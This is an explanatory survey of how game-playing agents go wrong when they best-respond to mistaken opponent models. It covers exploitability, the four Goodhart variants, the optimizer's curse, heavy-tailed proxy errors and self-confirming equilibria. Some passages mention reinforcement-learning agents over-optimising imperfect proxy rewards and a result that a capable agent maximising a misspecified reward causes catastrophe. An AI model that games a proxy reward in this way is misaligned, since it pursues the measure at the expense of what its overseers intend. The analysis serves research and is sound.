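# When learning agents optimise against a wrong model of their opponents

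## Games, opponent models and Goodhart's law

An agent that plays against others usually has to act before it knows what they will do. A common approach is to estimate how the others choose their actions and play whatever does best against that estimate. Researchers call the estimate an opponent model and the reply a best response. The method is used in poker programs, automated negotiation and simulated robot soccer. It is appealing because real opponents have habits and make mistakes that an agent can exploit if it knows them. But what the agent earns depends on what its opponents actually do, so a strategy that is optimal against the estimate can do badly in the game.

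### Games and what a strategy can guarantee

In game theory, a game consists of a set of players, the actions available to each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that represents how good the outcome is for that player. A strategy gives the probability of each action in every situation the player can distinguish. In rock-paper-scissors, "always play rock" is a strategy, and so is "play each move with probability one third".

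In a zero-sum game the two players' payoffs add up to zero in every outcome, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Two-player poker is zero-sum, and so is rock-paper-scissors if a win counts +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Games without this property are general-sum. *Game Theory Week 1*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives the example of two drivers who approach each other in a country without traffic rules. Each picks left or right, and both get 1 if they pick the same side and 0 if they do not, so their interests never conflict and they only need to coordinate.

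A best response is a strategy with the highest expected payoff against the other players' given strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to what the others actually do. If a player best-responds to a mistaken belief about the others, the result need not be a Nash equilibrium. Rock-paper-scissors has one equilibrium, in which both players choose each move with probability one third. Drivers choosing a side of the road have an equilibrium in which everyone drives on the left and another in which everyone drives on the right.

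Two-player zero-sum games have a further property that general-sum games lack. Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, describe it as an amount that one player can guarantee as her expected gain even if the other knows her strategy. This amount is the value of the game, written *v*. It gives a fixed point from which to measure how risky a strategy is. If *u*(*s*, *t*) is the expected payoff of strategy *s* against an opponent who plays *t*, the exploitability of *s* is

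ex(*s*) = *v* − min *u*(*s*, *t*),

where the minimum runs over every strategy *t* that the opponent could use. In words: take the value of the game and subtract the lowest payoff to which an opponent can hold *s*. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, use an equivalent formula for poker. An equilibrium strategy has exploitability zero. Exploitation is the opposite measure, *u*(*s*, *t*) − *v*, and says how far above the value *s* scores against one particular opponent *t*. The same strategy can be high on both.

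In a general-sum game, playing an equilibrium strategy does not give a player the same protection, because the opponent may be following a different equilibrium. A driver who keeps left gets a payoff of 0 on meeting a driver who keeps right, even though each is playing half of an equilibrium. This mismatch cannot happen in a zero-sum game because, as Johanson and colleagues note, any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

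### Opponent models, explicit and implicit

Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, treat a model of another agent as a function that takes part of the history of play and returns a prediction, for instance of the agent's next action or goal. The term "opponent modelling" comes from early work on chess and similar games, and many researchers use it even when the other agent is a partner.

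The simplest explicit model is a table of frequencies. In fictitious play, which dates from 1951, each player counts how often the other has chosen each action, treats those proportions as the other's strategy, and plays a best response. A single table misses any pattern that depends on circumstances, so later methods keep separate tables for different situations, such as what the opponent does after a loss. The number of tables grows quickly. Ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors can unfold in about 3.5 billion ways, and an agent that kept a table for each would need a very long time to fill them.

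The same difficulty arises on a larger scale in poker. To model an opposing program, Johanson and colleagues grouped similar situations, typically watched five million hands, and counted how often the program folded, called or raised in each group. Where they had never seen the program act, they assumed it would call. Any model built from such counts needs assumptions to fill the gaps in the data.

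An implicit model is part of the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks its actions, and has no table or separate prediction. During training, the policy absorbs the habits of the agent's partners, and those habits show only in how the agent plays. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, counts even a system that treats other agents as noise, or assumes no adversary exists, as having a crude model of them. Albrecht and Stone point out that explicit models are easier to inspect. With an implicit one, an observer mostly has to vary the opponent and watch the score.

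*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) reports results for language models in a repeated game of hide-and-seek with two actions and 50 rounds per match. The seeker gets +1 for choosing the same action as the hider and −1 otherwise, and the hider gets the reverse. The game's value is zero, and a player in either role can guarantee that score on average by tossing a fair coin every round. After reinforcement learning, one model scored 38.3 per match as seeker and 33.4 as hider against an opponent that follows "win-stay, lose-shift", a rule that repeats an action after a win and changes it after a loss. Against GPT-5.4, a stronger language model from OpenAI, the same model lost 8.6 per match as seeker and 17.5 as hider. The loss as hider is 0.35 per round, which tossing a coin would have reduced to zero on average. Xie and colleagues have no matching scores from before the training,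 so it is unclear how much of either result the training caused. Still, the model did much worse against GPT-5.4, and this could not be seen from its high scores against win-stay, lose-shift.

A separate test of GPT-5.4 itself, in the same work, suggests that the model is worse at estimating its opponent's beliefs than at replying to a correct estimate. The test was small, with 54 decisions from six recorded matches. GPT-5.4 picked the best action in 66.7% of them when it had to work from the history, and in 96.3% when the researchers supplied the opponent's true beliefs.

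### A worked example

Suppose an agent has watched an opponent play rock-paper-scissors and models it as playing rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. Paper beats rock and loses to scissors, so under this model it earns an average of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 a round. Rock earns 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, and scissors earns 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. The best response to this model is to play paper every round.

| Strategy | Payoff per round if the model is right | Payoff per round against constant scissors | Exploitability |
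|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| Always paper | +0.1 | −1 | 1 |
| Always scissors | −0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Each move with probability 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The modelled opponent favours rock only slightly, but the best response is to play paper every time. Expected payoff is linear in the agent's move probabilities, so whenever one move has even a slightly higher expected payoff than the others, the best response is to always play it.

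The gain is also fragile. Constant paper earns the opponent's share of rock minus the opponent's share of scissors, so a shift of five percentage points from rock to scissors wipes it out. An opponent who switches entirely to scissors wins 1 per round, ten times the agent's expected gain. The best-response calculation does not account for how confident the agent is in its model. If the agent thinks that either its model is right or the opponent will switch entirely to scissors, it should be more than 91% sure of the model before it prefers constant paper to uniform play.

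The risk shows up in real contests. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) reports how strategies performed in 1,000-round matches against 43 programs from rock-paper-scissors competitions of the early 2000s. Always playing paper lost by an average of 613.5 points per match, and by 999.2 against the opponent that exploited it most. Choosing each move at random with equal probability averaged 0.

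But uniform play also averages 0 against a program that always plays rock, so it gives up many points it could have won. Greenberg, the best program in the population, won 288 a match on average, and none of the 43 programs took more than about 4 from it. A program written specifically to beat Greenberg might take more. Greenberg extends an earlier winner that runs many predictors of the opponent side by side and plays the strategy that has scored best so far. Modelling opponents can clearly improve results, but it is dangerous to rely entirely on one model that may be wrong.

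### How a model comes to be wrong

The simplest cause of a wrong model is too little data. If the agent estimates from 100 rounds that its opponent plays rock 40% of the time, the standard error is about five percentage points. An opponent who actually plays uniformly will play rock 40 or more times in 100 rounds roughly one time in ten, and the agent would then be responding to chance variation. With 10,000 rounds, the standard error falls to about half a percentage point.

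An accurate model can also become wrong when the opponent changes. Johanson and colleagues imagine a player who has studied an earlier version of a poker program and now meets a new release, which plays perhaps three quarters of its hands as before and the rest in some unknown way. More data about the old version would not help. Albrecht and Stone list changing behaviour among the field's open problems, because another agent may do almost anything next. Some methods give recent observations more weight, but this leaves the agent with less data to work with and so increases sampling error.

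The hardest case to correct is a misspecified model, one whose set of possible hypotheses does not contain the truth. One of the 43 programs plays rock, paper and scissors in strict rotation. An agent with a single frequency table will correctly learn, with increasing precision, that this opponent plays each move a third of the time. It will conclude that every reply earns 0 on average, although an agent that noticed the rotation would win every round. No amount of data can fix the error, because the table cannot represent how the next move depends on the last one.

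An agent with a wrong model of its opponent may not discover the error. A Bayesian agent, which spreads probability over several hypotheses and shifts it as evidence comes in, learns only which of its hypotheses does better than the others. Albrecht and Stone point out that all the probability can settle on one model that is still almost arbitrarily wrong. An agent can run statistical tests that reject a model outright, but these tests don't show what is wrong with it.

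Even a very large set of hypotheses may exclude the truth when an agent is playing a game, as Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain in *Embedded Agency*. Outside games, a theorist can usually assume without contradiction that the set contains the truth. But if two players are both trying to win at rock-paper-scissors, assuming that each can predict the other better than chance leads to a paradox. Each would use its prediction to change its own move, which would make the other's prediction wrong. Game theory avoids this paradox by letting the players randomise, but an equilibrium assumes that each player already has a correct model of the other. Explaining how an agent could learn that model is harder, and the known general solution that Demski and Garrabrant describe requires unlimited computing power.

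These causes partly overlap. If a model assumes that an opponent's behaviour is fixed, an opponent who adapts also falls outside its set of hypotheses.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law comes from a remark that the British economist Charles Goodhart made at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975. In the early 1970s, central banks had begun to steer inflation by setting targets for the quantity of money. Each country tended to pick the measure of money whose relationship with national income had looked most stable. In an account that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975, and that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. He therefore said that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".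 He meant this as a humorous throwaway line, based on limited observation and no deeper theory. Others have since extended it to any proxy that stops tracking the goal once somebody optimises it, and Demski and Garrabrant list four mechanisms by which this happens: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

For an agent with an opponent model, the proxy is the expected payoff against the model and the goal is the payoff against the real opponent. Manheim argues that models of opponents are approximations, so over-optimising against them can fail in the same ways as over-optimising any other proxy. In the worked example, the agent relies on the opponent playing rock more often than scissors. That pattern may have held for as long as nobody exploited it. By playing paper every round, the agent exploits it as much as the game allows and gives the opponent a reason to change.

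In rock-paper-scissors the damage would not last long. Suppose the agent's table holds 100 rounds when the opponent switches to scissors. After five or six losses the counts favour rock, and the agent switches too. With 10,000 rounds in the table it still switches, but only after about five hundred losses, because the data that protected it against chance now slows it down. The agent can correct itself because it sees the opponent's move in every round, whatever it plays. In many games it would see less. A poker player who folds, for example, does not see the other hand. An agent whose own choices hide the relevant evidence may settle into what game theorists call a self-confirming equilibrium, in which its beliefs fit everything it observes but are wrong about the rest. An agent with a misspecified model may see all the evidence and still be unable to represent what it means. When does learning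 lead an agent to a reply like constant paper, and when does it keep the agent playing it?

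## How optimising against an estimate goes wrong

An agent has a model *m* of its opponent's real strategy *t*. Its goal is to maximise *u*(*s*, *t*), the payoff from playing strategy *s* against *t*, but it optimises the proxy *u*(*s*, *m*). The proxy can be nearly right for most strategies and badly wrong for the one the agent picks as its best response, because that strategy often scores highest partly due to errors in the model.

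### The four variants in a game

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines the regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial variants for any proxy. Many of its examples concern wind speeds and exam scores, but the definitions also apply to games.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. An agent that has seen only some of an opponent's play will by chance rate some strategies a little too high and others a little too low. If it then picks the strategy with the highest estimate, it tends to pick one it has overrated more than most.

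Extremal Goodhart occurs when the search takes the agent outside the situations in which it learned the model. Suppose a poker agent has mostly seen small bets, and its opponent has called two thirds of them. An agent that assumes this rate holds for bets of any size will bet enormous amounts on its good hands, but the opponent may call large bets far less often, and mostly with hands that beat the agent's. The calling rate may always have fallen as bets grew, and the model left this out because it hardly mattered for small bets. Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency. Or the opponent may follow a different rule when the stakes are high, which they call a change in regime. Demski and Garrabrant liken the step from regressional to extremal Goodhart to the step from interpolation to extrapolation. They consider extremal failures harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes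 sharply and often with little warning. In poker the problem is closely related to overfitting, since a best response can depend on situations for which the model has almost no data.

In causal Goodhart, the agent's own action breaks the pattern it relies on. Suppose the opponent folds to most bets because the agent has so far bet only on strong hands. The model's folding rate is correct, and the best response to it is to bet on weak hands too. But once the agent does this, the opponent has less reason to fold. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to building so many windmills in a region that they alter the wind.

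Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with different goals, who knows what the first agent is optimising and acts on it. An opponent who knows that the agent counts its opponent's moves can play extra rock, wait for the agent to switch to paper and then play scissors. Such an opponent usually uses one of the other mechanisms, by adding noise, pushing play into unfamiliar situations or changing what causes what.

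The blog post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be very useful, and that the regressional variant does not resemble what the original law was about. The second objection is fair for games, because Goodhart was describing regularities that break down when they are used for control, and noise alone does not cause that. Noise does make the agent overconfident, by an amount that is easy to calculate.

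### Why the best-looking strategy disappoints

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies what happens when a decision maker estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. Suppose ten strategies are equally good, and the agent's estimate of each is unbiased with a standard error of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will still be too high by 1.54 on average. This overestimate grows slowly with the number of strategies, from 0.56 for two and 0.85 for three to about 2.0 for 30 and 3.2 for 1,000.

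Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that an agent does not, on average, underrate the strategy it picks. Let *b* be the strategy with the highest estimate and *b*\* the one that is really best. The estimate for *b* is at least as high as the estimate for *b*\*, and the true value of *b* is at most that of *b*\*. So the agent overrates *b* by at least as much as it overrates *b*\*. The error for *b*\* averages zero, because *b*\* is the best strategy whatever the estimates are, so the error for *b* must average zero or more.

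Disappointment is greatest when all ten strategies are equally good. If one option is clearly better than the rest, the agent usually picks it because it is better. But disappointment shrinks more slowly as the gaps between options widen than Smith and Winkler first reported. They originally gave an average disappointment of 0.22 for three options spaced one standard error apart, but a correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raised the figure to 0.54 after they found an error in their simulation.

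Choosing the highest estimate also does less harm when the estimates are all too high or too low together, and more when their errors go in opposite directions. The errors go in opposite directions in rock-paper-scissors, because the estimated payoffs of the three moves always add up to zero. Suppose the opponent really plays each move a third of the time and the agent has watched 100 rounds. The estimate for each reply has a standard error of about 0.08, and the highest of the three estimates will on average be about 0.085 a round, although every reply really earns 0. The agent in the earlier example expected 0.1 a round from constant paper, which is only slightly more than it would expect on average against an opponent with no weakness.

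The mistake does not directly lower the agent's average score against that opponent, because paper does as well as any other move. But the agent has gained nothing by abandoning uniform play, and other opponents can now exploit it.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a Bayesian prior, a judgement of what values were plausible before the data came in, which pulls high estimates down. This is simple for an agent with beliefs about an opponent, because it can reply to the average of the possible opponents. Ganzfried and Sun (2016), in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*, prove that a strategy's payoff against a probability distribution of opponents equals its payoff against their average. Suppose the agent starts its table with 100 imaginary rounds divided evenly between the three moves, and then sees 40 rocks, 30 papers and 30 scissors. Its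 model now gives rock 36.7% and scissors 31.7%, and the expected gain from paper falls from 0.1 to 0.05. This forecast is more sensible, but the agent is just as exposed as before because its best response is still to play paper every round. The correction also depends on a reasonable prior, and Ben-Haim asks where the decision maker is supposed to get one.

### Errors with heavy tails

When errors are normally distributed, a strategy with a higher estimate is still a better bet. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that this depends on how common very large errors are. They define the proxy as the goal plus an error and study how the goal changes as one selects ever higher values of the proxy. When both goal and error follow a normal distribution, the goal keeps rising. The correlation between goal and proxy among the top candidates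 goes to zero, but extremely slowly.

The result changes if the goal has a maximum and the errors follow a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution in which enormous values are rare but not negligible. At first, selecting for the proxy improves the goal. Beyond some point, a very high proxy score almost always comes from a very large error, because no value of the goal could have produced it. The score then gives almost no information about the goal, and the expected goal falls back to what a random choice would give. As a rough guide, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that with a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and goal, selecting a smaller share than the top 49% of candidates can already be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

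Those results assume that the size of the error is independent of the goal. Without that assumption the goal can fall without limit, as in a case El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct where the worst options have the heaviest-tailed errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, examine such dependence more generally. In the normal case it makes little difference. The goal still rises without limit provided it varies more than the error, an outcome they call benign. They also construct a case in which large errors tend to go with small values of the goal. Optimising the proxy then drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the errors have a lighter tail. The effect of optimising therefore depends on which options have the large errors, as well as on how heavy the tail is.

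When the estimate comes from an opponent model and the game has fixed stakes, the payoffs are bounded, so the error cannot follow a true power law and the loss cannot be infinite. The dependence is more worrying, because a strategy may look excellent against the model because it relies on the situations the model gets wrong.

A small simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang comes close to opponent modelling. An algorithm recommends content to a user for 100 rounds, and the user's stated preferences drift towards what they have already seen. The measure used to choose between algorithms underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 candidates, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The candidate that scored highest on the measure, with 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal, while another candidate scored 56,539 on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard the example as compelling evidence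 about real systems, but it does show that a modest mistake about another party's reactions can make the top-ranked choice a very poor one even when the measure and the goal are strongly correlated overall.

### A bound when the opponent does not react

Against an opponent with a fixed strategy, there is a limit to how much a wrong model can cost. Let *R* be the range of payoffs, the highest minus the lowest. Let *d* be the total variation distance between model and truth, which is half the sum of the differences in probability over all the opponent's actions:

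*d* = ½ Σ |*t*(*j*) − *m*(*j*)|.

Turning *m* into *t* requires moving a total probability of *d* from some actions to others. Each unit of probability moved changes a strategy's expected payoff by at most *R*. So for every strategy *s*, the payoffs *u*(*s*, *t*) and *u*(*s*, *m*) differ by at most *Rd*.

Now let *b* be the best response to the model and *b*\* the best response to the real opponent. Then

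*u*(*b*, *t*) ≥ *u*(*b*, *m*) − *Rd* ≥ *u*(*b*\*, *m*) − *Rd* ≥ *u*(*b*\*, *t*) − 2*Rd*.

The first and last steps each use the limit just derived, and the middle one holds because *b* is the best reply to *m*. The agent therefore earns at most 2*Rd* less than it could have if it had known the truth. Ganzfried and Sun argue similarly that an agent whose model is slightly off will do only slightly worse.

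In rock-paper-scissors, *R* is 2. Suppose the model predicts 40% rock, 30% paper and 30% scissors, but the opponent really plays 30%, 30% and 40%. Then *d* is 0.1 and the bound is 0.4. Always playing paper, the best response to the model, earns an average of −0.1 a round. Always playing rock would have earned 0.1, so the actual loss is 0.2. More data tightens the bound. Against an opponent who plays uniformly, *d* averages about 0.056 after 100 rounds, which gives a bound of 0.23 a round. After 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 0.023.

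In games with many moves, the errors accumulate. If the model is off by 0.01 at every decision, then over 50 decisions the predicted and actual distributions of complete games can be about 0.4 apart. The relevant error is the model's largest in any situation the agent might reach. *Model-based Multi-agent Policy Optimization with Adaptive Opponent-wise Rollouts* (2021) derives a bound for games with many steps and several opponents, and measures each opponent model by its worst error over all states. A model that fits past play closely can have a much larger error in situations the agent has not yet seen, and a best response may lead the agent into them. Extremal Goodhart is therefore compatible with the bound, because in such cases the agent has underestimated *d*.

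The bound does not hold under causal and adversarial Goodhart, because its derivation assumes that *t* stays the same. In the earlier example of constant paper, even if the model was perfect, with *d* equal to 0 and so a bound of no loss, the agent loses 1 a round once the opponent switches to scissors in reply.

The derivation of the bound works again for the repeated game if *t* is the opponent's whole rule for reacting. Win-stay, lose-shift, for instance, is a fixed rule even though the moves it produces keep changing. To use such a rule as its model, however, the agent needs to know how the opponent would respond to play the agent has never tried, and past rounds contain no direct evidence of that.

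### Manheim's multi-agent failures

Manheim builds on the four variants to classify what goes wrong when several optimising agents interact. He defines a multi-agent failure as a case where an agent that can do well in some circumstances acts in a way that makes its own outcome worse because of what other agents do. No agent has to intend the harm, and the system as a whole need not fail.

Some of these failures involve no adversary. In what Manheim calls accidental steering, several agents together push a system past a point none would have reached alone. For example, two pricing programs on Amazon, each following a simple linear rule, drove the price of an ordinary biology book to tens of millions of dollars. In coordination failures, agents with compatible goals get in each other's way, as when researchers compete for grants with resources they could have used for research.

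In Manheim's simplest model of adversarial optimisation, a victim wants a high value of *x* but sees only a noisy reading of it. The amount of noise depends on a second quantity, *y*, which the opponent can see but the victim's metric leaves out. The opponent wants *x* to be low, so it selects cases where *y* is large. The victim still chooses the highest reading, which is now mostly noise. This is the selection effect again, except that the opponent controls the standard error. With ten equally good options, tripling the standard error raises the average disappointment from 1.54 to about 4.6.

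In a further model, an opponent exploits the victim's own optimisation. The victim's metric is its goal plus an error *X*, and the opponent, after seeing this, chooses as its metric its own goal multiplied by *X*. If *X* averages zero, it is negative as often as positive, so a high product does not indicate whether the opponent's goal has a high or low value. Once the victim selects states where its own metric is high, *X* tends to be positive in those states, and a high product goes with a high value of the opponent's goal.

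In input spoofing, the opponent produces public events to corrupt the model that the victim builds from them. Manheim's example is a trader who illegally posts orders and quickly cancels them to lure others into buying or selling. If the victim chooses which data to collect, the opponent can plant sources that look especially informative. The opponent can also filter events, hiding true ones so that the rest mislead, for instance by trading in private venues. There is a separate literature on deliberately manipulating a learner's beliefs, but in these models the manipulation can succeed if the victim simply treats its observations as if nobody had arranged them.

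In goal co-option, the last of Manheim's five modes, the attacker directly alters the victim's reward function, data labels or output, bypassing the opponent model. Manheim calls the list conceptually complete, though limited mainly to failures between two parties. In an earlier blog post, *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, Manheim hoped that the five modes were exhaustive and did not overlap, but was not sure of either.

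### Are such failures unavoidable?

Manheim argues that these failures are unavoidable, at least with current approaches. Even Go has far more possible positions than the universe has atoms, so any player must simplify. Manheim also cites a theorem by Conant and Ashby, which implies that any attempt to control a system will be imperfect if the system is more complex than the model of it. Opponent models are also approximations, so they have the same problem. In the paper's discussion section, Manheim calls it "unquestionable" that the failures will continue to occur, but in the conclusions he describes the same failures as "mitigable or avoidable if anticipated".

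The premise that all models simplify supports only the milder of these positions. Imperfect control means the agent gets less than the best possible result, whereas Manheim's definition of failure requires the agent to harm itself. Many simplifications don't change what the agent does. If an opponent plays 45% rock, 30% paper and 25% scissors, the 40–30–30 model is wrong but still leads to the right reply, paper. When an error does change the reply, the loss is at most 2*Rd* as long as the opponent does not react.

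Some agents need no opponent model. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees an agent at least the value of the game against any opponent. This counterexample to the general claim is narrow, because the agent has to know the rules and payoffs and be able to solve the game. Markets, fisheries and online rating systems, from which Manheim takes many examples, do not meet those conditions.

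In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained agents on imperfect proxies for the true reward in small simulated environments, collecting 30,400 data points. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation increased. They call the effect common but not universal, and they derive a rule for stopping early that provably avoids it. The figure would probably be higher with an adversary trying to make the proxy fail, but these experiments had only a single agent. Karwowski and colleagues also cite a proof by Skalse and others that no non-trivial proxy reward is guaranteed to be safe from such exploitation. The proof does not show how often exploitation happens, and the 19.3% figure covers only one set of environments.

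How strongly an agent optimises also matters. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe if it maximises a reward specified with too little information. It also proves that an agent given little information about the true reward can still improve on the status quo if its capabilities are suitably limited.

Manheim says, more carefully, that complex enough systems necessarily contain the prerequisites for these failures. That does follow from the premise. Whether a failure then occurs depends on how hard the agents optimise and whether others respond to them. With many agents deployed for a long time, some will probably meet these conditions, though the premise doesn't guarantee it.

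*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) gives a more optimistic result. It proves that agents in an infinitely repeated game eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium if they repeatedly draw a hypothesis about their opponents from their current beliefs and plan a reply to it. Simulations of five repeated games with copies of a small language model, Qwen 3.5-27B, agreed with the theory. But the proof excludes games such as rock-paper-scissors, and it assumes that the agents' initial beliefs give some weight to the truth, which a misspecified model does not. The guarantee also covers only the play that actually takes place, so an agent can remain wrong indefinitely about how the others would respond to a move it never makes.

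## Equilibria in which wrong beliefs are never contradicted

An agent that wrongly expects a move to turn out badly will keep avoiding it, so it never gets the evidence that would correct its belief. Economists define such stable states in two closely related ways, as self-confirming equilibria and conjectural equilibria. Both definitions place weaker requirements on players' beliefs than Nash equilibrium does.

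### Self-confirming equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, each player best-responds to its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) keeps the first condition and relaxes the second. Beliefs need to be correct only along the path of play, the situations that arise when everyone follows their strategy. Players may be wrong about other situations, and different players may be wrong in different ways. Every Nash equilibrium is therefore self-confirming, but many self-confirming equilibria are not Nash equilibria.

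A small game adapted from an example in Fudenberg and Levine (2009), *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, shows the difference. A peasant can either eat some seed corn or plant it. Planting yields four units, and a dictator then decides whether to take one unit or all four. In this version, taking all four sets off a revolt that leaves the dictator with nothing.

| What happens | Peasant's payoff | Dictator's payoff |
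|---|---|---|
| Peasant eats the seed | 1 | 0 |
| Peasant plants, dictator takes one unit | 3 | 1 |
| Peasant plants, dictator takes everything | 0 | 0 |

The dictator would take one unit, but the peasant does not know about the revolt and expects to lose the whole harvest. Planting is worth the risk only if the peasant puts the probability of the low tax above one third. A more pessimistic peasant eats the seed every season and gets 1, while the dictator gets 0. Both would do better if the peasant planted, but there is never a harvest to tax, so the peasant never sees what the dictator would do.

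This is a self-confirming equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because eating the seed is not a best response to the dictator's real strategy. The same outcome could occur in a Nash equilibrium if the dictator did intend to take everything. The dictator would lose nothing by intending this as long as nobody planted. The review *Learning and Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) reports that in any two-player game, if everyone in the same role has the same beliefs, every outcome of a self-confirming equilibrium is also the outcome of some Nash equilibrium. An observer who sees two agents settle on a Nash outcome therefore cannot conclude that their beliefs are right.

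With three players, wrong beliefs can support outcomes that no Nash equilibrium allows. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (1999), in *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, discuss a game in which player 1, and then player 2, can continue or quit. If both continue, all three players get 1. If either quits, player 3 picks left or right without knowing who quit. Left gives player 1 a payoff of 3 and player 2 a payoff of 0, and right does the reverse. Both will continue if player 1 expects right and player 2 expects left. They would not both continue if they held the same belief, because player 1 continues only if the probability of left is at most one third, and player 2 only if it is at least two thirds. If player 3 would in fact choose left, player 1 misses a gain of 2 every time, and the other two benefit from the mistake.

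Players who know each other's payoffs can sometimes avoid these errors by reasoning. A peasant who knew about the revolt would work out that the dictator prefers the low tax. In the three-player game, players 1 and 2 will agree if they know player 3's payoffs and player 3 prefers the same direction whoever quit. Dekel and colleagues show that players 1 and 2 can still disagree if player 3's preference depends on who quit, because they may have different views about whom player 3 will suspect.

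The original definition of self-confirming equilibrium assumes that players see all the moves that were made, but in a sealed-bid auction they may learn only the winning bid. Less information generally leaves room for more wrong beliefs. The definition still rules out some behaviour, such as Fudenberg and Levine's example of purely speculative trade, which cannot continue because some traders must lose and will notice their losses.

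### Mistakes that produce evidence and mistakes that prevent it

A wrong belief can also lead an agent to act in a way that shows it is wrong. Fudenberg and Levine compare the two cases in their article on the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that a relationship estimated under one government policy may change when the policy does. In their corn game, the dictator has promised to take one unit in peacetime and all four in war, and war comes half the time. The peasant expects 1.5 from planting, and so plants. There is no revolt in this game, and taking everything gives the dictator 4.

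An econometrician now compares revenue under the two tax rates, finds that it is 1 when taxes are low and 4 when they are high, and recommends always keeping taxes high. The peasant stops planting and revenue falls to zero. This is causal Goodhart, since the new policy breaks the pattern it was based on. But the dictator can see the collapse and will probably return to the old policy.

In Fudenberg and Levine's example of the opposite case, two countries compete for foreign investment. Each unit of investment is worth 3 in total if the country grants the investor a monopoly (1 to the country and 2 to the investor), and 4 under competition (3 to the country and 1 to the investor). An international agency wants the highest possible total and has both countries grant monopolies. Occasionally one government refuses, and the investor moves everything to the other country. The agency therefore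 sees a total of zero in countries without monopolies and at least 3 in countries with them, so it keeps the policy. If both countries dropped monopolies together, the investor would still invest, and the total would be 4 in each.

The agency has plenty of data on what happens when one country refuses monopolies and the other grants them, but none on what happens when both refuse. Random refusals would fill this gap slowly. If each government refused independently 10% of the time, both would refuse at once only 1% of the time. So an agent can try a move many times and still be wrong about what would happen if others made it too.

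### Conjectural equilibrium and the Wellman–Hu market

The second definition grew out of an idea of the economist Frank Hahn, who argued in 1973 that equilibrium requires that new data no longer lead agents to revise their theories (recounted in Esponda and Pouzo, 2026, *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*). *Conjectural Equilibrium in Multiagent Learning* (Wellman and Hu, 1998) applies the idea to learning agents. Each agent has a conjecture *c*, where *c*(*a*) is the result it expects from action *a*. In a conjectural equilibrium, every agent takes the action *a*\* that is best according to its conjecture, and *c*(*a*\*) is what actually happens.

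Here the agent's conjecture has to be right only for the action it takes, whereas a Nash equilibrium would require the conjecture to be right for every action the agent could take. The agent also doesn't need beliefs about the other agents themselves. It may predict only a price, for instance, without considering whose decisions produce it.

Wellman and Hu studied this in a generic market in which agents exchange goods. When all the agents trade as if their own orders had no effect on prices, the result is a conjectural equilibrium. Wellman and Hu then introduced a strategic learner, which assumed that the price of a good would change in proportion to the amount the learner traded, and estimated the slope of this linear relationship.

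The system reliably converged, and the strategic learner's predictions came true. But the final result depended heavily on the learner's initial belief. Depending on that belief, the learner did better or worse than it would have without trying to model the other agents.

A simpler market with one seller shows how an agent can predict correctly and still do poorly. Suppose the price is 12 − *q* when the seller sells *q* units, and producing them costs *q*²/2. The seller believes that the price is *A* − *sq*. It keeps the slope *s* fixed and adjusts *A* until the predicted price matches the real one. To maximise profit under this belief, it chooses the quantity at which marginal revenue, *A* − 2*sq*, equals marginal cost, *q*. Since *A* − *sq* = 12 − *q* when the prediction is correct, the seller produces *q* = 12/(2 + *s*).

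| Believed slope *s* | Quantity sold | Price, predicted and actual | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (takes the price as given) | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 1 (correct) | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| 4 | 2 | 10 | 18 |
| 10 | 1 | 11 | 10.5 |

A seller who believes the slope is 10 sells one unit, predicts a price of 11 and gets it. It thinks a second unit would push the price down to 1, and because it never sells two, it never learns that the price would really be 10. A moderate error does little harm here, and a seller who believes in any slope between 0 and 4 earns more than one who takes the price as given. Beyond 4, the seller sells so little that it would earn more by ignoring its influence on the price.

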